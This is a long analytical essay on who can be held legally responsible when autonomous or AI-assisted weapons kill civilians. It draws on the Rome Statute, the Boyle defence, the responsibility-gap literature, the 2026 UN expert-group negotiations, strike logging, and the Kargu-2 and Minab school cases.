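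A state that breaches international law owes full reparation, but it may be impossible to make it pay. The International Court of Justice can hear a claim only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran brought a case there over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting that it had broken the law.

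### Individuals and war crimes

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, allows the court to imprison people for war crimes. Two of the war crimes it lists could fit the strike on the boat. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects. The other, which the statute lists only for wars between states, is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

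Article 30 of the statute generally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the 2014 case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the court's appeals judges decided that this wording means virtual certainty. A commander who knows that the munitions might hit a boat, and hopes they will not, is therefore unlikely to meet the test.

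The earlier tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was stricter with defendants. The judges who convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić in 2003 over the siege of Sarajevo held that someone attacks civilians "wilfully" if they act recklessly, but not if they are only negligent. Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and taking it without justification. The two courts might therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same commander.

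The United States, Russia, China, Israel and Turkey have not joined the Rome Statute, although the International Criminal Court can try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory. National courts can often try a wider range of offences. An American court martial, for example, can convict an officer of involuntary manslaughter through culpable negligence, or of dereliction of duty, without proof that the officer wanted anyone to die.

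### Commanders and subordinates

A commander can also be criminally responsible for crimes committed by subordinates. Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires that the commander had effective control over the forces who committed the crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent it, punish it or refer it for investigation. "Should have known" is much easier for a prosecutor to prove than the knowledge Article 30 requires, because it covers a general who did not know that a unit was killing prisoners but never asked why it kept reporting none.

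A weapon that selects its own targets is not a subordinate in the legal sense, so command responsibility does not extend to it. Command responsibility depends on somebody else having committed a crime, and the war crimes above require a state of mind that software does not have. The duty to punish makes no sense either, because a commander can ground a faulty munition but cannot put it on trial, and grounding it would not deter other munitions.

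The rule still applies to the people using the weapon. If the crew deliberately drew the box over a fishing fleet, their commander could be guilty of failing to stop them. But if the crew made an honest mistake, there was no war crime, so the commander isn't liable under this rule for failing to supervise them. The lower standard for commanders therefore helps much less with accidents than it first appears to.

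### Manufacturers and the courts

Victims' families who sued a manufacturer for compensation would not have to prove that the company intended to kill anyone. In the United States, however, they would face an obstacle in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water.

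The court held, by five votes to four, that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers that the contractor knew of and the government did not. The majority reasoned that the choice between safety and fighting ability belongs to the government, and that contractors would pass the cost of lawsuits on to it. Setting the munitions' matching threshold is such a choice. If the air force approved a setting that detects more radars but also wrongly matches more boats, the manufacturer has a strong defence.

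*Boyle* allows a claim if the product departed from the specification, but a claim over a wartime strike can still fail for other reasons. Relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner sued both the United States and the makers of the warship's air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the whole case in 1992. It held that the government had kept its immunity from suits over wartime combat, and that the companies owed no duty of care to people the armed forces fired on, even by mistake.

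Courts in the victims' own country offer little more. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting its courts hear claims over war crimes that German forces committed in the Second World War. State immunity does not necessarily protect the company, but a company abroad may have no assets that a local court can seize.

European law is becoming more favourable to people injured by software. A European Union directive that member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026 treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. No court has yet decided whether it helps the families of people killed by a weapon in a foreign war. Those families would also need evidence about the code. In the United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, Turkey insisted that nothing in the expert group's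 report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

### Three failures of the same munition

In one version of the strike, the commander has read the test report and knows there is an 86% chance of at least one wrongful strike in the larger box of 1,000 square kilometres. The commander launches anyway, although another weapon was available.

The state would very probably be responsible, because its forces did not take a feasible precaution. Convicting the commander in The Hague would be much harder. The prosecution could not easily show that the commander intended to attack boats, and an 86% chance of at least one wrongful strike falls short of virtual certainty. If the commander flew three such missions, that chance would rise to 99.8%, so the verdict might depend on whether the judges considered one launch or all three. The case would be clearer if the report had warned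 that the munitions always match one model of boat radar and the commander knew that 20 boats in the harbour carried it. Even then, the excessive-harm crime would require the expected harm to be clearly excessive.

The Department of Defense would call the strike on the boat an "unintended engagement". Human Rights Watch noticed that the 2023 directive changed the term's meaning. The 2012 version covered force that damaged people or objects that operators had not intended to target, while the current one covers force used *against* them. If a strike on a correctly identified radar harmed a family living beside it, that harm might therefore have counted before 2023 but not since. A Pentagon official told the organisation that the department had meant to broaden the definition. Neither version of the directive sets a penalty.

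Now suppose that nobody knew about the danger. When two civilian signals arrive almost simultaneously, a software fault mixes their pulses into a pattern that matches an enemy radar. The air force ran sensible tests, but none produced this combination. The crew did not know and could not reasonably have known, so neither they nor their commander committed a war crime. The state may have committed no breach, for the same reason. The manufacturer might lose the *Boyle* defence if the code did not meet the specification, but the 1992 decision suggests that an American court would reject the claim anyway. The families could be left with no one to hold legally responsible for the deaths.

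This position holds only until someone discovers the fault. Israel had reported the drift in the Patriot's clock two weeks before the Scud struck Dhahran, so the Army already had information about the danger. If the radar hunters' crew recovered a munition's data after the strike on the boat, and the air force then launched munitions running the same software over another harbour, the air force would repeat the commander's error from the first version of the scenario.

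In the last version, the munition works perfectly. An analyst labels a recording of a civilian navigation radar as an enemy air-defence radar, an engineer loads it into the library, and the munition attacks the boat because it fits the profile. Similar mistakes have happened with weapons that people aimed. On 7 May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had put a Yugoslav military supply office at the wrong address and military databases did not show the embassy there. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for acting on another agency's mistake. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others.

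The state is less likely to escape responsibility in such a case. In June 1998, two successive Eritrean bombing runs hit the same neighbourhood in the Ethiopian city of Mekele, including a school. The commission that judged claims from the war between the two countries did not think Eritrea had aimed at the school. It thought two computer-aimed attacks were very unlikely to miss in the same way by chance, and that both aircraft might have carried the same wrong targeting data. In 2004 it held Eritrea liable for not taking all feasible precautions, without having to establish who had loaded the data.

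The crew's ignorance would not protect an analyst who knew the radar was civilian and wanted the boats destroyed. The Rome Statute covers someone who commits a crime through other people, even if those people are innocent.

| Who might answer | Commander ignores the error rate | Nobody knew of the fault | Staff load the wrong profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Very probably | Perhaps not, if testing was reasonable | Yes, if checks were careless |
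| Individual, for a war crime | Only if excessive harm was virtually certain | No | Only if someone acted knowingly |
| Superior, for subordinates' crimes | Only if the launch was a crime | No | Only if the loading was a crime |
| Manufacturer, in a US court | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |

### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for machines that learn, whose makers may no longer be able to predict what they do. Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, applied the idea to weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He started from the principle that a just war requires somebody who can answer for each death. His example was an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered.

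Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commander or the machine itself could be held responsible for unlawful harm by an autonomous weapon. The programmers may have warned that the system could attack the wrong targets, and the more it learns for itself, the less they determine its choices. The commander accepted a risk by sending it, but Sparrow thought it unfair to blame commanders for actions that their orders did not determine. The machine cannot be punished in any meaningful sense, because it cannot suffer. Since none of the three could fairly be held responsible, he concluded that it would be unethical to use such a weapon.

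The argument is about machines far more independent than the radar hunters, whose fixed library and threshold determine how they respond to a signal. *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, made a legal argument that applies more widely. It accepted that someone who deliberately used an autonomous weapon to kill civilians would be guilty. In other cases, it argued, the requirement of intent would protect operators, command responsibility would not cover a machine's conduct, and immunity would block most civil claims. It gave this lack of accountability as a reason to ban the weapons, because there would be little deterrence and no justice for victims.

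A common reply is that commanders are responsible for the decision to deploy. Michael Schmitt, an American professor of military law, argued in 2013 that a human can still be responsible when no human controls an individual engagement, because somebody decided to use the weapon there. This seems right but incomplete, and it exposes a difficulty in Sparrow's treatment of the commander. The commander can fairly answer for behaviour that was foreseeable, and launching a weapon near civilians when its behaviour was not foreseeable is itself a serious fault. But the reply does not establish who is responsible when a reasonable launch goes wrong through a fault no one could have found, because the commander made the decision but did nothing wrong.

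Others reply that state responsibility is enough. It does not depend on finding a guilty individual, as the Mekele case shows. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in a 2016 article that international law should develop "war torts", under which states would have to pay for serious violations of humanitarian law even if nobody had acted wilfully. She accepted that criminal law would often fail to hold anyone responsible when an autonomous weapon caused the harm. Her proposal would put pressure on governments, which choose and buy the weapons. But compensation paid by a state may not deter an officer who ignores a test report, and at present victims' families can seldom compel a state to pay.

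The gap in responsibility also predates autonomous weapons. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship watched a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, then aimed the guns themselves and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators found that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital. Ann-Katrien Oimann and Fabio Tollon argue in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* (2025) that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility rather than in advanced technology.

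These precedents weaken the claim that autonomous weapons create a new kind of gap in responsibility, but they do not make the gap acceptable, and the weapons could widen it. The gunship's crew at least had to decide to fire at that building. In the radar example, an analyst, an engineer, a tester and a commander each make part of the decision days or months before the strike, and each can reasonably say that someone else's part caused the deaths. More of the harm then results from what the law considers honest mistakes, which criminal law already treats leniently.

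In 2022, Marta Bo, Laura Bruun and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) argued that states first need to clarify what the law requires of people who develop and use these weapons. Until they do, it is difficult to say whether anyone has failed to meet those requirements. This diagnosis is more practical than Sparrow's, because an investigator could blame the commander in the first failure much more easily if a rule prohibited launching over a harbour without a count of civilian transmitters.

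According to UNODA, a more recent SIPRI report, presented to delegates in March 2026, described procurement as the stage at which officials carry out legal reviews and specify how people will interact with a weapon. The specification could also show who accepted a given error rate, and for which surroundings. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* holds that commanders remain responsible as autonomy increases. That may well be right, but a court may still be unable to punish a commander who breaches this duty.

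### Proposals to criminalise recklessness

If the commander in the first failure cannot be convicted under the Rome Statute's standard of knowledge, one remedy is to make recklessness enough. Judges could do this by reading "intentionally" broadly. Bo has argued that the crime of attacking civilians may cover people who foresee a risk and accept it, a state of mind that many civil-law countries treat as a form of intent.

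In 2013 Jens David Ohlin, an American criminal lawyer, objected to treating the acceptance of a risk of civilian deaths as an intent to attack civilians. Commanders who launch a lawful attack on a barracks often know that it may kill civilians nearby, and the law allows this if the expected harm is not excessive. That rule would be hard to keep if accepting the risk counted as intent. He preferred a separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians, which could also carry a lighter sentence and a more accurate label than those for a deliberate massacre.

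The main military objection is that all use of force involves risk, and judges who know how an attack ended may think its dangers were obvious beforehand. An officer might therefore hesitate to switch on a missile defence that could save a ship's crew. Defining recklessness carefully reduces this worry, because only an unjustified risk is reckless. Switching on a ship's gun with missiles seconds away would usually be justifiable, whereas it would be hard to justify launching over the harbour with an 86% chance of hitting a civilian object when another weapon was available.

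A less discussed difficulty is that recklessness depends on what a person knew, so a commander who had never opened the test report would be harder to convict than one who had read it. Lawmakers could close this loophole by making the commander confirm in writing, before launch, the expected number of wrongful strikes. They could also punish gross negligence, though that would expose junior staff such as the analyst to prosecution for errors made under great pressure. Neither change would help where the fault was unknown.

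Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers landmines, offers a modest precedent. It requires member states to punish people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules. States could put a similar duty in a protocol on autonomous weapons and specify that it covers recklessness. They would first have to agree on rules for the weapons, because otherwise there would be no specific breach to punish.

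### The accountability paragraphs of the September 2026 elements

The expert group was far more cautious. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS text that delegations revised in 2026, contained no new crime. It stated that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain "at all times responsible and accountable" for their decisions, because responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Armed forces and campaigners both accept this. The principle prevents a government from blaming the software, but it does not guarantee that anyone is at fault. If a hidden defect makes the munition sink the boat, nobody may have done anything wrong.

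The draft went further by directing states to ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control". In the example, that chain could include the general who authorised the mission, the officer who chose the box and the crew that launched. The draft did not specify which of them would answer for the target library, or whether the analyst and the manufacturer's engineer belonged to the chain. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* quotes a slightly more concrete formula from an earlier list of possible points of consensus, under which human operators and commanders apply humanitarian law through a chain of responsible command.

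In response to the phrase "human command and control" in the December draft, Stop Killer Robots emphasised that chains of command must always be human. It welcomed the accompanying measures on training and displays, which help users understand the weapon. It also urged states to keep everything in the draft that supports meaningful human control, which it regards as a condition of accountability. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged delegations to keep the responsible chain of command so that a human could assess whether an attack complied with the law. The United Nations General Assembly also linked the human role in the use of force to responsibility and accountability in resolution 80/57.

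By 3 September the draft's opening sentence used "responsible" in its first half and "accountability" in its second. Russia proposed using both ideas in both places, according to the United Nations transcript. The United States wanted time to think, because delegations did not agree on what "accountable" meant. The word might be a synonym for "responsible", or refer specifically to holding people to account after a violation. The difference matters to the fishermen's families because an officer can be responsible for getting a launch right even if no procedure exists to make that officer answer for getting it wrong. No delegation objected to the draft's next paragraph, which the United Arab Emirates understood as also placing responsibility on individuals and not machines.

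Delegations argued longer over what governments would have to do about violations. The December draft would have required states to take "all appropriate steps" to prevent and suppress violations by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction, which is close to the wording of the landmine protocol. In the same transcript, the United States asked to limit the duty to violations of a state's own obligations. It thought American courts could not try, for example, someone in American jurisdiction who had broken a rule that binds only another country. The chair had removed the word "appropriate", and Israel wanted it restored. Turkey wanted the duty to cover only a state's own territory and called jurisdiction a more contested concept, although the landmine protocol, which Turkey has joined, also uses it.

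Turkey's change would limit the rule to a state's own territory, which could have serious consequences for this kind of weapon. A state's crew might launch the munitions from a base abroad at a target in a third country. The state could then argue that the paragraph did not apply because no part of the attack took place on its territory, though it would still have its other legal duties to deal with war crimes.

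The December draft had also required effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents. On the morning of 3 September, the chair said he had reduced this paragraph to its essence to avoid dictating internal matters, according to the United Nations transcript. That afternoon, the United Kingdom pointed out that the shortened sentence no longer stated what the mechanisms were for. The United States and the United Kingdom preferred "need to" over "must" because they saw no existing legal obligation on this point. Russia wanted states only to be "encouraged", while Panama asked to keep "must". Russia, supported by India, also wanted "encouraged" for measures such as guidance and training, while Switzerland, Ireland and Sweden defended "should".

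Another paragraph asked states to take the prohibitions and requirements into account during the weapons' design and development as well as their use. Russia called it redundant and wanted it deleted. Brazil replied that design was the most critical phase and that nothing else in the text covered the point in the same way, and Pakistan thought the group could accept some repetition. The paragraph would not make a manufacturer liable to anyone, but it could help show what a careful designer should have considered, such as whether the library could distinguish a fishing boat from an air-defence site.

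The group adopted its report the next day. The report includes measures on responsibility and accountability, the chair told the preparatory meeting, according to another United Nations transcript. These measures do not change the criminal or civil tests above, because the elements are not binding. Shortly before adoption, Turkey said that accepting the paragraphs with "must" did not mean accepting them as settled customary law. At the preparatory meeting, Austria warned that many different national approaches and interpretations could undermine the application of international law.

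A rule would have to be more specific than any of these paragraphs to identify a responsible person. It could require every order to name the officer who approved the target library, the one who accepted the error rate for that area and the one who authorised the launch. Armed forces are already familiar with the idea. Britain's rules for military AI make named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations, and Directive 3000.09 requires people who authorise or operate autonomous weapons to do so with appropriate care. The officers would need the power to refuse, because without it they would only be there to take the blame.

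Naming officers would make it much easier to deal with a commander who ignored a test report or a section that loaded the wrong recording, but it would not help with the fault that nobody could have found. The state would have to pay compensation for deaths caused by that fault without proof of any breach, and the December draft did not require it to do so.

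## Records, investigations and redress after a strike

Any of the three failures that could sink the fishing boat would leave the same evidence in the water: wreckage, three bodies and fragments of a munition. Only the air force would hold the data an investigator needs to find out whether a commander ignored a test report, a software fault mixed two signals or an analyst mislabelled a recording. The families' chances of redress therefore depend largely on whether that data was kept and who is allowed to see it.

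### What survives the explosion

| Record | What it would help to establish | Where it is after the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and test reports | What the commander knew and authorised | Headquarters |
| Software version and target library | Whether a fault or a wrong entry made the boat match | On the ground, if the crew kept a copy of what it loaded |
| Settings | The box, the time limit and the matching threshold | On the ground, if the crew kept a copy |
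| Operator actions | What the crew saw, and when it launched or tried to stop the attack | The launch station |
| Flight path, received signal and match score | Where the munition was and what it detected | Lost with the munition, unless it sent them by radio |

Records of most of what people did before launch can survive, because they did it on the ground, but the explosion destroys the munition's own data. Without a record of the signal the munition received, engineers can work out which known radars would have matched its library of radar signals, but not what it detected.

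The munition could transmit some of this as it dives. For example, a slow radio link that carries 10,000 bits a second could send 25,000 bytes during a 20-second dive. If each pulse takes 16 bytes to describe, that is enough for a short summary of the decision and about 1,500 pulses. Giving away the munition's position by transmitting hardly matters seconds before it explodes. Jamming is a bigger problem, because armies most want weapons that work without a link in the places where data is least likely to get through.

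The other possibility is a protected memory unit. Aircraft flight recorders can survive a crash and a fire, but they weigh several kilograms and are not designed to withstand a warhead exploding beside them. A unit that did survive would usually land where the enemy could collect it.

If the signal reaches engineers, a fixed library makes the munition easy to investigate. They can run the signal through the same software, with the same library and threshold, and reproduce its decision. The replay would show the two sets of pulses mixing, or a match with the mislabelled entry. If the commander was at fault, the replay might show nothing unusual, and the important evidence would be the test report the commander had.

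### What a log shows about a trained classifier

Replay is less informative if the weapon carries a camera and software that has learned to recognise military trucks from examples. If it strikes a school bus, a good log would contain the picture, the label "military truck" and a score of 0.93. Running the software again would produce essentially the same label and score, but would not show what about the bus made the software label it a truck. Nor can investigators assume that answers with this score are right 93% of the time, unless testers have checked.

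Investigators can alter the picture and run the software again. If the score fell to 0.2 after they painted out the luggage on the roof, the luggage evidently mattered. But features can work in combination, so painting out one at a time may miss the cause. Some tools instead colour the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced the result most. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several of these in 2018 and found that some produced much the same colouring after they had scrambled what the network had learned. An investigator who relied on such a tool could be convinced by a wrong explanation.

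An inquiry can often determine responsibility without knowing why the software mistook a bus for a target, because legal responsibility depends on what people did and what they should have foreseen. Investigators can run the software on 1,000 pictures of buses with luggage, count the mistakes and check whether the testers ever tried such a picture. Engineers repairing the software have a greater need to know why it failed. Otherwise, they may train it to recognise that particular bus while it remains liable to attack others.

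Logs of human decisions are similarly limited. They can show that an operator approved a strike four seconds after a picture appeared, but not what the operator understood. A recording of the screen would at least show whether the bus was visible.

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS required states to investigate incidents that might involve violations of humanitarian law, but it had no clause on what a weapon must record or how long anyone must keep the data. A state could therefore set up an investigating office that had almost nothing to examine.

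### How armed forces investigate themselves

Under the 1949 Geneva Conventions, states must search for people suspected of the gravest war crimes and try them or hand them over to another state for trial. Rule 158 of the ICRC's study of customary law requires states to investigate all war crimes that their forces or nationals allegedly committed.

These duties begin with an alleged crime, which is a problem when a machine may have malfunctioned. An air force that attributes the strike on the boat to a technical fault may see no crime to investigate, although only an investigation could establish the fault. The December draft's broader trigger, an incident that "may involve violations", would have made it harder to refuse an investigation on those grounds.

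In the United States, a commander usually appoints an officer to take statements, collect documents and recommend action. Criminal investigators may take over if the evidence points to a crime. These investigators have access to secret material and to people who understand it, but they belong to the same military as the people they are investigating. Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute and the Center for Civilians in Conflict examined 228 American investigations of civilian harm from 2002 to 2015 and found that investigators had visited the site in only 16% of them. An investigator who doesn't visit the site depends almost entirely on the military's own records, so mistakes in them can carry over into the findings.

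After the mistaken strike in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon hired specialists in civilian harm and, in 2023, issued a standing instruction on preventing and responding to it. Hegseth has since dismantled most of the units that did this work. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reported that he had cut several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that the team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had gone from ten people to one.

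The written guidance has meanwhile grown. NDTV reported that a Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg the April 2026 targeting doctrine puts more emphasis on reducing civilian harm. The doctrine also says that commanders are accountable for following the law of war whatever automated tools they use, but people are still needed to map schools and answer families' letters.

### Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim about an autonomous attack on people comes from the *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The UN panel monitored an arms embargo, and it was interested in the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, mainly because someone had sent it to Libya in breach of that embargo. The panel could establish the breach without finding out how any particular drone had chosen its target.

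The panel's passage on the Kargu-2 is less definite than often assumed. It says that remotely piloted aircraft *or* autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 hunted down convoys and retreating fighters in 2020. It adds that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which describes what they could do. The panel published no flight log or operator's account, and it did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed.

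Newspapers went further. Syriac Press' *Turkey likely used lethal autonomous weapons systems in Libya* (2021) reported that the panel had found likely autonomous use against human targets for the first time. The manufacturer, STM, says an operator has to press a button before the drone can attack. The company's denial and its advertising are both weak evidence, because STM benefits from seeming advanced to buyers and restrained to diplomats.

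It is well established that the drones were in Libya, and fairly well established that they took part in the fighting. They may have attacked autonomously, but nobody has confirmed that they did. A control unit's settings or a crew member's testimony might settle the question, but neither has become public in more than five years.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reported that weapons analysts had identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk. A Tomahawk is a cruise missile that flies to a target people have chosen, so this was not an attack by an autonomous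 weapon. The dispute over AI is about how the school got onto the target list.

The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite pictures show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 picture shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019, seven years before the strike, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database. That record might have saved the school. Officers at Central Command then built the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Middle East Eye.

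Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, whom Bloomberg did not name, described several other failures. Leaders wanted an overwhelming first day, which left less time to check targets. No civilian-harm specialist looked at the site. Some staff relied too much on Palantir's Maven targeting software and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

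Staff entered the site into Maven with its old military label, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. But no published evidence shows that an algorithm mistook the school for a base, since the wrong label was older than the war plan. Staff working by hand from the same database might have made the same mistake, as the CIA did with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. AI probably contributed by leaving less time for somebody to look again and by giving people the false impression that something else was checking. According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir added a function after the strike that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, which suggests that such a check was feasible beforehand.

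The officials' account deserves some caution because nobody outside the institution can check it against the file, and an account of small mistakes by many people suits an institution that would prefer not to blame anyone in particular.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had launched an indiscriminate attack and acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident. This is consistent with the officials' account that the missiles hit the building their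 planners had picked.

According to the mission, American forces acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while the officials blamed an uncorrected label on the building. Both accounts may be true, but the difference could matter because correcting an old database would not have exposed a false report about a commander.

The timing of the strikes is also unsettled. The munitions specialist N.R. Jenzen-Jones told Reuters that the pictures suggested simultaneous or nearly simultaneous strikes (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*), but a photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) put them about 40 minutes apart. The launch records would settle the question. If there was such a gap, somebody might have seen the result of the first strike in time to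 stop the second missile.

### The unpublished report

Central Command opened a formal investigation in March under a general from outside the command. By September, officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers then told staff they planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Almost three weeks after the 3 November elections, the Pentagon had still not publicly explained the strike, according to a summary of reporting by The Atlantic. The reporting also found that members of Congress needed Hegseth's personal approval for support on visits to the region.

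The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the investigation's final report within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon says the investigation is still under way, and it could delay the start of those 30 days by not finishing the report. A deadline that ran from the date of the strike would be harder to avoid.

The Army has also not published its report on an Iranian drone strike that killed six American reservists in Kuwait on 1 March, but a general briefed at least three of the bereaved families in November, one of them for about three hours, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The heavily redacted report found that "every effort" had gone into preventing deaths. Several relatives were frustrated by a lack of accountability, and a surviving officer has called for an independent investigation.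 If American soldiers' families distrust the Army's investigation of itself, Iranian families have even less reason to trust one.

### Why wreckage rarely shows who chose the target

At Minab, fragments were enough to identify the missile and point to its owner, but they would reveal much less about how autonomously a weapon had operated. Many drones can either fly under an operator's control or search for targets themselves, and the difference may be only a setting. Video of a drone diving at a truck would look the same in either mode. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in an attack.

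Investigators occasionally find a physical clue, such as the missing antenna in Zaporizhzhia. But a missing antenna is ambiguous, because some piloted drones use a fibre-optic cable instead of radio, so investigators also have to look for a cable. A recovered computer may show that a drone carried software for recognising people, but not whether the software was running. Under paragraph 25 of the September 2026 elements, the answer depends on whether people had already determined the specific target, and wreckage can't show what they ordered or discussed.

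Some rules would therefore be much easier to check than others.

| Possible rule | What an outsider with a captured weapon could check |
|---|---|
| No target profiles of people | Whether the software recognises people, though another copy may differ |
| No learning during a mission | Whether the software can change its own targeting |
| Limits on area and time | The settings, if the memory survives |
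| A person must choose each target | Very little without orders and operator records |

Nobody can tell from a crater whether the weapon was autonomous, so enemies could keep a banned weapon and deny it. This strengthens the objection that they would ignore a treaty. But armed forces already accept a duty to weigh civilian harm before firing, even though a crater can't show whether an officer did so. Verification matters most where secret cheating would bring a large military advantage. A government might reasonably accept an unverifiable duty to keep records, yet want inspections before it gave up autonomous missile defences.

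### What armies and families want from the records

Armed forces have good reasons of their own to record what their weapons do. The Defense Science Board often could not establish the exact causes of the Patriot shootdowns because it lacked data, and a force that cannot find a fault may lose another aircraft to the same fault. Records can also protect operators. The Army board blamed the tactical director for not stopping the interceptor that destroyed the F/A-18. A recording of his display would have shown what evidence he had in those seconds, which might have cleared him or confirmed the finding.

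Those purposes do not require publication, which can hinder them. People speak more freely to an investigator who wants to repair a weapon than to one who may help to prosecute them. For aircraft accidents, the American military often runs two inquiries. A safety board looks only for causes and may promise witnesses confidentiality, while a separate board gathers evidence that the military can release and use in court. Armed forces could copy this for autonomous weapons, provided both inquiries received the same machine data, because the public inquiry would have little evidence without the logs.

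Campaigners want the result to reach people outside the military. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the United Nations Human Rights Council to ensure robust independent investigations of all violations in the war. Amnesty International conducted its own inquiry and found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 structures in the adjacent compound. It called for those responsible to be held to account. Outside investigators can establish well what was hit and by what kind of weapon, but they cannot see what the planners had on their screens.

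The two sides' interests overlap more than the dispute over Minab suggests. Ryan Costello of the National Iranian American Council argued that withholding the findings risks repeating the errors, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. Mark Esper, a defence secretary in Trump's first term, told Bloomberg that the country should acknowledge and fix its mistakes. If the right people in the military read an unpublished report, they can still use it to correct a database, but publishing it lets others check that they did.

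### Sealed logs and confidential review

The military objection to disclosure is serious enough to justify controlling who reads the log of an attack, but it does not justify failing to keep one. A full log of the radar hunters' attack would contain the target library and the threshold, which the air force has to keep from the enemy, and sensor footage would reveal the sensor's range.

In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to preserve a record without revealing it. For the radar hunters, a computer could combine the software, library, settings and orders into one file before launch and calculate a *hash*, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one character of the file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The air force would give the hash to an outside body and keep the file. If a boat sank, the air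 force would show the file to an agreed investigator, who would recalculate the hash and compare it with the one the outside body held.

A file that contained only the corners of a box and a time limit would have relatively few possible versions, so an enemy could hash each one until it found a match. Adding a long random number to the file prevents this.

The method proves only that nobody has changed the file since the air force submitted its hash. It does not prove that the file was accurate or that the munition was running the software in it. A dishonest air force could submit one library and load another. A tamper-resistant chip in the munition could calculate the hash from what was loaded, but outsiders would then have to trust the chip. The air force could also refuse to open the file, but other governments would see the refusal and could draw their own conclusions.

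Someone outside the chain of command must also be allowed to read the secret parts of the records. Governments already allow this in some cases. A British judge, Charles Haddon-Cave, has been hearing evidence in closed sessions about alleged unlawful killings by special forces in Afghanistan. A panel of judges and engineers with security clearance could examine a weapon's log and publish its conclusion, for example that the library contained a wrong entry, without publishing the library itself. Campaigners would have to accept findings they could not fully check, and they would trust the panel only if it sometimes found against the government.

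### Payment without a verdict

Families can sometimes get money without a court ruling. In 2019 the US Congress authorised the Pentagon to make voluntary payments for civilian deaths and injuries, initially up to $3 million a year. These payments are not an admission of fault, and the law required a commander to judge that the recipient was friendly to the United States, which would be difficult for a family in Iran to satisfy. The full $3 million would come to about $19,000 for each of the 156 people Amnesty International counts as killed in Minab.

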